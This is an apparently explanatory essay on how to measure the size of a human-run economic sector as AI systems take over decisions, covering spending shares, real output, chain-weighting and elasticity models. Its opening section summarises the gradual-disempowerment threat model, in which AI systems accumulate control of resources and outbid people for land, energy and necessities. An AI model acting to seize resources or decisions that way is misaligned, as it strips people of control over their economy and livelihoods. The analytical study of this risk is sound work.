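# Measuring the Weight of a Human-Run Sector: Spending, Real Output, Resources, Investment and Force

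## What counts as a human-run sector and what its share could show

A human-run sector is the part of an economy in which people make the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or buys from it. The AI-run sector is the part in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make most of those decisions. Most of today's economy is still human-run. If AI systems come to run much of it, the size of the remaining human-run sector will depend on how it is measured, because a sector can take 99% of all spending and make up 1% of output.

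Spending on a good is its price times the quantity sold. Suppose machines produce vastly more of everything they make while the supply of haircuts and live concerts stays the same. Machine-made goods may become so cheap that buyers spend nearly all their money on haircuts and concerts, even though these would be a tiny share of the economy's output at the old prices.

AI already shows a gap of this kind, in the opposite direction. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated that AI computation in the United States added about $251 billion of value in 2025 at that year's prices, under 1% of gross domestic product (GDP). At 2023 prices, the figure was $31.2 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy. The second figure is about 125 times the first because they estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by some 94% a year. They measure quality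 by benchmark scores, and they concede that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Interest in such shares comes partly from a worry that AI could disempower people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they depended on human participation. They argue that AI could gradually remove that dependence, without a sudden takeover, until people are disempowered, which the paper defines as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

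Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay well off, perhaps by owning capital or receiving state transfers, while AI systems control a growing share of the economy's resources and decisions. GDP rises fast, and the prosperity can hide the shift. Eventually almost all economic activity might go into AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure working toward goals that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living drops, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they chose.

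In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. Or firms might neglect the supply chains that keep people alive, because human customers have become too small a part of the market to be worth serving.

A sector's share measures only its relative size. The human-run sector could fall from half of output to a hundredth while everyone ate as well as before. People could also become unable to afford food and heating even if the sector's share stayed the same. Anyone looking for absolute disempowerment would have to check what people can buy, starting with necessities.

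To track the relative kind, Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. Ordinary accounts divide income broadly between pay for work and returns to property. An AI system's earnings go to its owner, so they are counted with other returns to property, such as the rent on a warehouse. A separate AI share would distinguish them. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. They give no procedure for calculating any of these measures.

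Korinek and McKelvey have since supplied one for GDP. They imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that imports its electricity and labour from the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025 they add about $110 billion of computing for research and training to $164 billion of revenue from AI services, then subtract about $23 billion for power and staff.

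The island is defined by computation, though, and defining it by who makes the decisions would put the boundary elsewhere. A law firm whose partners use AI research tools remains human-run, but the value of the tools counts toward AI GDP. A bakery chain in which an AI system sets the menu, prices and shifts is AI-run, but only the computing would count toward AI GDP. The AI-run sector could therefore grow large while AI GDP stayed small.

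### Staff, managers, owners and customers

People can staff a business, direct it, own it, or be its customers. Most businesses today have people in all four roles, so there has been little reason to distinguish them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mainly humans producing things for other humans, and note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP. AI makes it easy to imagine businesses in which people fill only some of these roles.

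| Business | Do people staff it? | Do people direct it? | Do people own it? | Does it serve people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory under AI management, belonging to a pension fund | Hardly | No | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Clinic where an AI system decides and a nurse delivers | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Mine with driverless machines and human managers | Hardly | Yes | Possibly | Depends on who uses the metal |
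| Concert series that an AI system programmes, books and prices | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |

Only the mine is human-run.

Readers are most likely to object to leaving out the factory, since its profits go to people, such as retired teachers, who have a claim on it. How much control comes with such a claim varies widely. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares schemes for sharing the income from advanced AI. Under a basic income, citizens have only their vote for the lawmakers who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder. Citizens who own shares themselves can vote them directly. At the far end of the range, each citizen would be given some equipment with a switch to shut it down. A pension saver whose trustees do the voting is somewhere in the middle. If the trustees replace the AI management with people, the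 factory becomes human-run. Until then, people have some power over it without running it, and a measure of the human-run sector will leave that power out.

Whether people run a factory is a separate question from whom it serves. The factory might make garden furniture or cooling racks for data centres. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), writing about taxation, describe a possible stage at which autonomous systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI) create most economic value and also use a growing share of the economy's resources. At that stage, a power station managed entirely by people could sell all its output to machines and still belong to the human-run sector.

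In the clinic, it is hard to tell who decides. The AI system makes the diagnosis, picks the drug and ranks the patients by urgency, while the nurse gives the injection and comforts the patient. If the nurse sometimes refuses to give a drug that looks wrong, and the refusal stands, a person is making some of the operating decisions. If this happens often enough, the clinic becomes closer to human-run. A nurse who signs whatever the system recommends doesn't make the clinic any more human-run. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same doubt about politicians who formally pass laws but rely on AI systems to draft them, advise on them and explain existing ones.

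So the test is whose judgement settles the matter in practice. That is hard to observe, and counting decisions isn't enough, because an automated trading system can make millions of choices in a day and the single choice to have a trading desk may matter more than all of them. "Most operating decisions" has to mean most by consequence, so people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

The human-run sector differs from the "relational sector", which the economist Alex Imas described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value lies partly in a human having been involved. The concert series belongs to the relational sector because the audience wants human players, and it could still belong if an AI system were in charge of everything except the playing. The mine doesn't belong, whoever runs it, because copper buyers don't care who managed the digging. Forecasts that demand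 for human involvement will keep people in work are therefore about staffing, not about who will be giving the instructions.

### The labour share as a stand-in

Official statistics do not sort businesses by who makes the decisions, but they do report the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. Some writers treat this share as a measure of power. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans, where the rest goes to AI labour. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* (Nottingham) describes a scenario in which people keep their wage share "and thus influence".

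The labour share in the United States was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

The level of workers' share of income depends on what is counted as workers' income and as total income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures that divide pay and benefits by gross domestic income, a total for the whole economy. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different source, wrote that the share had stayed near 60% for over a century.

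AI's role in the latest fall is disputed. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) presents the view that a declining labour share is the "surefire marker" of businesses adopting AI agents. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, reports the opposite reading from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Commenting on the previous quarter's figure of 52.8%, then a record low, Daco argued that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. The long decline supports Daco's reading, since much of it came before AI systems could run a business. Because the labour share can fall twelve points while people remain in charge, it is a poor measure of who is in charge.

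The labour share also misleads in individual cases. The clinic raises it by paying out much of its income in wages, even though an AI system runs the clinic, while the mine lowers it even though people run the mine. Even a high labour share might come from the pay of very few people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) raises the possibility that the labour share stays above zero only because of a few top entertainers, while typical wages shrink as a share of GDP. The *Business Sector* series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database defines the labour share as pay divided by output in current dollars, so changing prices can distort it just as they can distort a share of spending.

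### Four kinds of influence

A share matters for disempowerment only if it stands for some way of affecting what happens, and Kulveit and colleagues touch on four.

Buyers influence what firms produce by choosing what to pay for. Suppliers of something others need have leverage because they can win concessions by threatening to withhold it, as workers do in a strike. Those who control investment decide which factories, power lines and data centres will exist in ten years. Those who command coercive force can override everyone else. As long as soldiers and police are human, though, a government has to allow for the chance that they will refuse an order.

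A large share may or may not bring any of this influence with it. If the human-run sector receives most of the spending, buyers are paying a great deal for what it produces. The share alone does not show who holds the money, because those buyers might be people or firms under AI management.

### A two-sector example

A small model with fixed numbers makes the measures comparable. An economy has two sectors, one human-run and one AI-run, and in the first year buyers spend 50 on the output of each. One unit is whatever a sector made that year, which could be a million haircuts in the human-run sector and a million software subscriptions in the AI-run sector. A unit therefore costs 50 in both sectors, and the relative price, which is the price of one good measured in units of the other, is one.

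AI output then rises a hundredfold, to 100 units, while human output stays at one. To sell that much more, AI-run firms have to accept a lower price relative to that of human output. The size of the drop depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities bought, divided by the percentage change in the relative price, ignoring the minus sign.

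Suppose the relative price of AI output falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, buyers take about 2% more of it relative to human output, and its part of spending grows. With an elasticity of 0.5 they take only about 0.5% more, which doesn't make up for the lower price, and its part of spending shrinks. At exactly one, the two changes cancel. If the elasticity stays the same however large the change, the whole relationship fits in one line:

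P(AI) / P(human) = [Q(AI) / Q(human)]^(−1/σ)

Here P is price, Q is quantity and σ is the elasticity. The formula needs no other constant because both ratios start at one.

Goods get cheaper as they become more plentiful because buyers benefit less from each extra unit. Forethought explains that prices stay in proportion to the benefit buyers get from one more unit of each good, since otherwise they could do better by buying less of one and more of the other. Suppose human output and the benefit of one more unit of it stay fixed. If the benefit of an extra unit of AI output halves each time its quantity doubles, its relative price also halves and relative spending doesn't change, which is the case of an elasticity of one. If the benefit falls by more than half, as it might for people who already have plenty of everything, spending shifts toward the human-run good.

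The model omits investment and any change in the quality of AI output between the two years. It also assumes that both sectors sell finished goods to final buyers, whereas most AI output today, as Korinek and McKelvey point out, is an input to other firms' production and nets out of GDP. The total amount of money doesn't matter, because doubling every price wouldn't change each sector's share of spending.

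Energy use has to be specified separately, because prices and output do not determine how it changes. At the start, the human-run sector uses 90 units of energy and the AI-run sector uses 10. A hundredfold rise in AI output could then take a hundred times the electricity, or it could come from better software running on the same supply.

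## Share of spending

A sector's nominal share is the price of its output times the quantity sold, divided by total spending. For the human-run sector in the two-sector example:

human-run share = P(human) × Q(human) / [P(human) × Q(human) + P(AI) × Q(AI)]

In the first year that is 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%. In the second year AI output is a hundred times larger, and the share depends on how far its price has fallen. Combining the definition with the example's price formula gives:

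human-run share = 1 / (1 + [Q(AI) / Q(human)]^((σ−1)/σ))

As AI output grows, the human-run share rises if the elasticity σ is below one, because the exponent is then negative, and falls if σ is above one. The table gives the results of the hundredfold rise, with the price of a unit of human-run output held at 50.

| Elasticity (σ) | Price of a unit of AI output | Spending on AI output | Human-run share |
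|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 16 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1.26 | 126 | 28% |
| 2 | 5 | 500 | 9% |

Human-run output is one unit in every row. If AI output rises a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5, buyers spend a hundredth as much on it as before, and nearly all their spending goes to the human-run sector. At an elasticity of 2, they spend ten times as much on AI output as before. If AI output rose ten-thousandfold instead, the human-run share would be 99.99% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1% at an elasticity of 2.

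An elasticity of exactly one keeps every share constant. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses a production function with this property to study wages. In its model, the pay of workers who neither compete with AI nor help to build it, such as doctors and teachers, rises exactly in line with GDP. The pay of workers whom AI can replace falls in absolute terms, because AI keeps getting cheaper. The pay of the engineers who build AI grows faster than GDP.

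### Which elasticity applies

The elasticity depends on what the two sectors sell. Human-run and AI-run mines sell the same copper, so no buyer will pay more for one mine's copper than for the other's. However much copper AI-run mines produce, its price can't fall relative to that of copper from human-run mines. If AI-run mines produced a hundred times as much as human-run mines, the human-run mines would receive about 1% of spending on copper. For live music, by contrast, the elasticity could be well below one.

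Economists don't have a figure for the whole economy, which would have to average over goods as different as these. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas complained that the profession has no data on how consumers' demand responds to prices, and called for a "Manhattan Project for data".

Existing estimates are for other choices. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.5 between production tasks, citing surveys of research on capital and labour that typically find a median of about 0.5. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use 0.67 for the choice between public services and private consumption, based on data from 17 European countries. In the two-sector example, an elasticity of 0.67 would give the human-run sector 91% of spending. But people may find a human-run accountancy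 firm much easier to replace than a school.

### The Baumol effect and the income effect

When a sector's productivity grows slowly, its relative price rises, and often its share of nominal spending does too. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who in 1967 expected city budgets to keep growing because schools and hospitals had little room to become more productive.

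Productivity growth in one sector can raise costs in another through wages. Suppose factories double their output per worker and can afford to pay much more. A hospital then has to raise its nurses' pay to keep them, even though they treat no more patients than before. Each treatment becomes more expensive relative to factory goods whatever the elasticity is, but the hospital's share of spending rises only if the elasticity is below one.

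Farming shows how a sector's share of spending can fall while its output grows quickly. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although farms produce far more food. People can eat only so much, so food became cheap and its share of spending fell.

Part of that fall came from rising incomes rather than relative prices. If everyone's income doubled and prices stayed the same, people wouldn't double their spending on bread. They might spend more on restaurants and private tuition. Economists call this the income effect. The share formula leaves it out, so doubling the output of both sectors doesn't change the calculated share.

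The income effect may be stronger than the effect of relative prices. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri on the long shift of economies from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They estimated that income effects account for over 75% of the shift and relative prices for about a quarter.

### A case in which machines multiply and labour gains

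Philip Trammell, writing for Forethought in March 2026, gives an example that contains both effects. People consume machine-made goods, K, and human work that they value for its own sake, L, such as a live performance. Their total benefit is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The function does not favour human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of benefit and human work can add at most 1, so people can live well without any human work.

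Prices are again proportional to the benefit of a little more of each good, here 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying by quantities gives labour's share of spending:

labour share = L·e^(−L) / [L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K)]

If L stays at 1 while machines multiply, the term for human work stays at 0.37. At K = 1 the machine term is 3.68, and labour's share of spending is 9%. At K = 5 the machine term falls to 0.34, and labour's share rises to 52%. At K = 10 the machine term is 0.0045, and labour's share is 99%.

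Each time the quantity of machine-made goods, K, doubles, the value of an additional unit falls by a larger percentage. It falls by 63% when K rises from 1 to 2, and by over 99% when K rises from 5 to 10. Both falls are more than half, which outweighs the doubling in quantity, so spending shifts toward human work.

Early on, labour's share of spending moves the other way, falling from 29% at K = 0.1 until K reaches 1. A falling human share in the early years of AI growth would therefore not by itself show where the share will end up, even if machines seemed to be pushing human work out of the economy.

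The function also makes human work a luxury. At K = 5, the average person spends 52% of their budget on human work, anyone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none, and the share approaches five-sixths for the very rich. Doubling K and L together, from 5 and 1 to 10 and 2, raises labour's share from 52% to 98%, whereas the constant-elasticity formula would leave it unchanged.

Trammell's example is a reply to standard models of automation, in which labour's share falls toward zero once machines can do everything people can. It shows that even a mild taste for human work could overturn that result. But in the real economy, Trammell expects this taste to slow the fall in labour's share, not reverse it.

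### Imas's case for the relational sector

Imas is more optimistic about the relational sector. Imas expects AI to make other goods cheap and people richer, and people to spend a growing share of their money on teachers, therapists, carers, performers and craftspeople. Labour's share of the whole economy could still fall, but Imas thinks it would remain substantial.

In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth. The ratio was much larger for categories with a strong human element, such as eating out, entertainment and education. An income effect would produce this pattern, but it is loose evidence about human involvement. A restaurant bill also covers food and rent, and the survey cannot separate those from what the diner pays to be served by a person.

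Imas has tested the motive more directly in experiments. In one, run with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some people, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. Imas takes this as a sign that people enjoy having what others want and can't have, a desire that more income does not satisfy.

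In another experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one generated by AI. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as something it could always make again. On the podcast with Patel, Imas described a version with either one copy or 500 and said that the number made no difference to the price of the AI print. That is a stronger result than the written figure of 21%, but in both accounts human-made art gains more from being rare.

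The experiments show that some buyers will pay extra for a human maker. They can't show what share of a much richer economy that extra payment would make up, and an art print is a favourable case. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Customers seemed to want human staff even though the product is very standardised.

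Even if Imas is right, the money might not go to the human-run sector, because AI systems can run relational businesses, like the concert series that an AI system programmes. Buyers' preference for human involvement supports the human-run sector's share only if buyers also care who is in charge, and none of these experiments tested whether they do.

### New goods, scarce time and other scarce things

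Trammell's main objection is that AI will do more than make today's goods cheaper. It will also invent new ones.

Coca-Cola illustrates the point. If the only other soft drink were 7Up, and companies produced more and more of it, people would tire of 7Up and Coke's share of spending would rise. The Coca-Cola Company can even limit its output to keep the price up, which workers as a whole can't do. Yet the original drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Competitors kept introducing new drinks instead of flooding the market with one, and each new drink attracted some of Coke's customers.

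Trammell applies the same reasoning to Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because they invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

New goods raise the maximum benefit machines can provide. Trammell replaces the machine part of the function with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N grows as people or AI systems invent things. If N grows as fast as K and L stays at 1, labour's share is 1/(1 + K), which is 50% at K = 1, 9% at K = 10 and 1% at K = 100. The share now falls as K grows instead of rising, even though the taste for human work is unchanged.

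This weakens Imas's evidence from household surveys. Today's rich and poor can buy the same goods, so comparing them shows how spending changes with income when the range of goods is fixed. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends today. The medieval rich probably spent more on human performers than the medieval poor did, but people today, though hundreds of times richer, spend almost nothing on them.

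Imas thinks occupations such as teaching, care and hospitality are a better comparison than performers. These occupations employ nearly 50 million Americans, while the whole US arts, entertainment and recreation industry is only 1.1% of GDP. Many of the jobs mix human contact with work that a machine could do. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms and also sits with frightened patients. Imas argued to Patel that if AI took over the forms, patients might still pay for the doctor to deliver the diagnosis.

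So the dispute is largely about how much of a doctor's fee pays for the presence of a human doctor. To test this, Imas proposes offering people the same service with and without a human in one part of it and measuring the difference in what they will pay. Until someone does this across many occupations, the 50 million jobs are an upper limit on today's relational sector rather than an estimate of it.

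Imas and Trammell both cite Joachim Hubmer's study of US spending. The study found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. It also found that labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. This supports Trammell on the direction of labour's share so far, but it doesn't rule out Imas's narrower claim that the share will stay substantial.

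Time is another obstacle. A concert takes an evening, and the cost of attending includes whatever else the listener could have done. Trammell's version for this case is:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-made experiences, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. When N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds one, the best choice is L = 0, even if human-made experiences are free. Below that point, the best choice is L = 1. If N is 1 or less, no quantity of machine-made entertainment is enough to cause the switch. If N is 2, the switch comes at about K = 0.7. In this version, scarcity no longer makes human work valuable, though it is as scarce as ever.

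The all-or-nothing switch comes from the function's simple form, and real people would divide their evenings. But the argument is hard to dismiss for anything that uses up attention, appetite or space at home. It is weaker for care that people need whether or not they have something better to do.

Human work would also compete with other scarce things. Trammell lists natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, fast transport routes, patented products and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. If land entered the original function on the same terms as human work, with a fixed supply and the same benefit, spending on machine-made goods would still shrink toward nothing, but labour's share would approach 50% instead of 100%. With nine such goods alongside human work, it would approach 10%. Spending on AI output could also stay high because some people never have enough wealth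 or because rivals use machines to outdo each other.

### Computing's share of spending

Computing is the best historical test of what happens to spending on something when it becomes far more plentiful. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti tracked the share of US private business income that is a return on the use of computers. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

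Extra computing became less valuable as it became plentiful because the rest of the work did not speed up with it. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Trammell offered Patel a "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months.

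Jones and Tonetti conclude that an elasticity below one would produce the falling share. But the elasticity can't have been far below one. If computing grew only a thousandfold relative to everything else after 2000, its share would have fallen from 4.3% to less than 0.01% at an elasticity of 0.5. With the same growth, a fall to 3.0% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.95.

New uses probably account for much of the difference. Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 applies to a fixed set of automated tasks, and they note that capital replaces labour more easily once machines can move into new ones. Trammell gives oil as an example where this effect dominated. Oil was first used as lamp fuel and later for cars, jet engines and plastics, so its share of GDP rose even as production grew a thousandfold.

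AI may be doing the same for computing. Patel observed that the H100, an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the arrival of better chips should have lowered its value. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rise in H100 rental prices at 40% in spring 2026, amid surging demand for AI models and coding agents. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the price at $3.28 an hour by September, up 22% in a month. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were turning to the H100.

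In the share formula, a good that becomes more plentiful always becomes cheaper relative to the other good, and the elasticity determines only by how much. No elasticity can therefore make a good's quantity and relative price rise together. If both rise, buyers must have found new reasons to want the good, which Trammell represents as a growing N.

The rental figures are too unsettled to show that the long decline has ended. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. The same month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that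 weekly prices rose for the H100 and fell for one of the newest chips. A temporary shortage can also raise rents for a year or two without a lasting change in what computing is worth.

Spending on AI models is closer to what the nominal share measures. Companies usually charge for these models by the token, a small piece of text. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39%. Spending therefore rose only 8%, after rising 40% the month before. That is still much faster than the economy grows, so these models' share of total spending was still rising. But because prices fell, most of that month's growth in use did not show up in the share.

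### When the state decides how much to buy

A government could require by law that humans keep providing some services, and pay for them from taxes. This would protect the services, but not necessarily their share of spending.

Bastani and colleagues modelled such services for the European Union, where public administration, defence, education, health and social work make up 18.3% of the economy. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percentage points of the tasks in the market sector but only 2.5 points in public services. Automation could be slower in public services because of the kind of work, regulation or people's preference for dealing with a human.

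Suppose the state keeps providing the same number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care, but rising wages make each unit cost 1.5% more relative to market goods. If the economy grows by 14% over the same period, public services' share of spending falls by about 2 points, to roughly 16%, even though their output hasn't changed.

If the state instead provides as much as people would choose to buy at cost, services grow by about 11% and their share rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Baumol effect is present, since the elasticity is 0.67, but it is small because relative costs change little. Bastani and colleagues leave out income effects and acknowledge that the share would rise more if people wanted disproportionately more health care or education as they grew richer.

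Human-run output is also fixed in the two-sector example, where the same elasticity would raise its share to 91%. Quantities change far more there, but prices are also set differently. Buyers in the example compete for a fixed supply, so the price rises to whatever they are willing to pay. The state pays what a service costs to provide, which depends largely on wages. Wages rise by only 2.8% in the model because public employers and private firms hire from the same pool of workers. Parents' willingness to pay for another teacher affects the share only if it changes the budget.

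Bastani and colleagues don't predict which rule governments would follow. Voters might demand better services, or families might pay for private ones. A human-run sector that depends on public money could therefore keep its staff and legal protection while its share of spending shrinks, because the budget grows more slowly than the rest of the economy.

### What a price measures

In a market, the nominal share depends on how much buyers would pay for a little more of each good, multiplied by how much of it they already buy. It is a poor measure of the total benefit they get. In Trammell's function at K = 10, human work receives 99% of spending, but machine-made goods provide 94% of the benefit. The machine-made goods are cheap because people already have so many.

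The share also shows which sellers receive the money, but that money may buy less than current prices suggest. At an elasticity of 0.5 in the two-sector example, the human-run sector earns 50 and a unit of AI output costs 0.005. At that price, the sector's income would buy 10,000 units, but only 100 exist, so anyone who tried to spend much of it on AI output would drive up the price. The human-run sector also still produces one unit, as it did in the first year, even though its share has risen from 50% to 99%.

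## Share of real output

A sector's real share is its part of total output after removing the effect of price changes. The usual way to calculate it is to choose a base year and value every year's quantities at that year's prices:

human-run share = P₀(human) × Q(human) / [P₀(human) × Q(human) + P₀(AI) × Q(AI)]

Here P₀ is a base-year price. Because prices stay fixed, a fall in the price of AI output doesn't reduce its weight. Like the nominal share, the formula leaves out AI output that nobody sells or prices.

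The choice of base year can determine the human-run sector's measured share of real output. The table shows this for the two-sector example with an elasticity of 0.5. AI output rises from 1 unit to 100 and its price falls from 50 to 0.005, while nothing changes in the human-run sector.

| Prices used | Human-run share in the first year | Human-run share in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's own (nominal share) | 50% | 99% |
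| First year's | 50% | 1% |
| Second year's | 99.99% | 99% |

At the first year's prices, a unit of AI output counts as much as a unit of human-run output, so the single human-run unit is about 1% of the total beside 100 units of AI output. At the second year's prices, a unit of AI output counts for a ten-thousandth as much, so the 100 units are about 1% of the total. Two economists who agreed on every price and quantity could therefore disagree about whether the human-run sector had collapsed or hardly changed. The choice of prices is also why Korinek and McKelvey's two figures for AI computation in 2025 differ so widely.

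Measured real growth depended on the choice of base year even before AI. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated US real GDP growth in 1998 using different base years. Growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Quantities tend to grow fastest for goods that become cheaper, and old prices give those goods too much weight. Computers were the main cause. Information-processing equipment made up 34% of US firms' equipment spending in 1998, but 48% of the total when measured at 1992 prices and 85% at 1960 prices.

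Whelan objects that using any fixed base year makes for an odd comparison. The computers of 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at 1992 prices, but nobody would have bought so many of them at those prices. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Measured at the old price of orange juice, output would rise enormously, but the only real gain would be free juice for people on the beach.

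### Chain-weighting step by step

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, used a fixed base year until 1996. It moved the base year forward every five years, and each move changed the growth rates of earlier years. Since then it has used chain-weighting, which keeps updating the prices.

To calculate the Laspeyres index for two neighbouring periods, statisticians value both periods' output at the earlier period's prices and divide the later period's total by the earlier period's. The Paasche index uses the later period's prices instead. The Fisher index is the square root of the product of the two. Multiplying the Fisher indices for successive pairs of periods gives growth over a longer time.

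Suppose AI output in the two-sector example doubles from 1 unit to 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, its price falls from 50 to 12.5. At the old prices, total output rises from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. At the new prices, it rises from 62.5 to 75, a factor of 1.2. The square root of 1.5 × 1.2 is 1.34, so real output grows by 34%.

Later doublings add much less:

| AI output | AI-run share of spending before the rise | Growth in total real output |
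|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 2 to 4 | 33% | 22% |
| 4 to 8 | 20% | 13% |
| 8 to 16 | 11% | 7% |
| 16 to 32 | 6% | 4% |
| 32 to 64 | 3% | 2% |
| 64 to 100 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Together these steps raise total real output 2.09-fold, and as the steps get smaller, the result approaches 1.98. In the limit, real output grows at each moment at the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, the AI-run sector's share is 1/(1 + Q), where Q is AI output, and adding up the growth makes total real output proportional to Q/(1 + Q). As Q rises from 1 to 100, that expression rises from 1/2 to 100/101, a 1.98-fold increase. Even if AI output grew without limit, total real output would at most double.

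Total output would have risen 50.5-fold at the first year's prices and 1% at the second year's. A single Fisher step between the two years gives a 7.1-fold increase, so when prices change this much, the result also depends on how often statisticians collect them.

The elasticity also matters, since the same hundredfold rise in AI output would raise total real output tenfold at an elasticity of one and about thirtyfold at an elasticity of two. In a 2002 letter for the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones gave an example in which spending shares stay constant. Consumers always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges, while computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow. Chained GDP grows at a steady 5%. Measured at fixed prices, growth rises toward 10% because the weight on oranges shrinks toward zero, even though consumers still spend half their income on them.

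### Why chained parts do not add up

Chain-weighting gives a sensible growth rate, but it makes real shares harder to calculate. To express chained output in dollars, BEA picks a reference year, sets real output equal to actual spending in that year, and applies the growth rates forwards and backwards. It does this separately for each part of the economy and for the total.

With the first year as the reference year, human-run output in the example is 50 in both years. AI-run output rises from 50 to 5,000 because its quantity rises a hundredfold, but total output rises only from 100 to 198. Dividing each sector's second-year output by the total gives 25% for the human-run sector and 2,525% for the AI-run sector.

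The two parts add up to far more than the total because the AI-run sector's own figure counts every unit of AI output as if it were still worth 50, while the total gives AI growth less and less weight as the price falls. The human-run sector's 25% comes from the same calculation as the 2,525%, so it isn't a share either, though it may look more plausible.

The discrepancy is smaller in official statistics, but still large enough to mislead. Whelan found that the 24 categories of US equipment investment, measured in chained 1992 dollars, added up to 15% more than the published total in 1998 and 46% more in 1960. The ratio of real information-processing investment to real equipment investment rose from 0.07 in 1970 to 0.50 in 1998, and some economists interpreted this as the technology's growing share. Whelan wrote that the ratio is "not a share at all"; information processing's share of actual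 equipment spending rose from 22% to 34%. Jones noted that if computer chips kept improving, the ratio of real equipment and software investment to real GDP might one day exceed one, as the AI-run sector's ratio does in the example.

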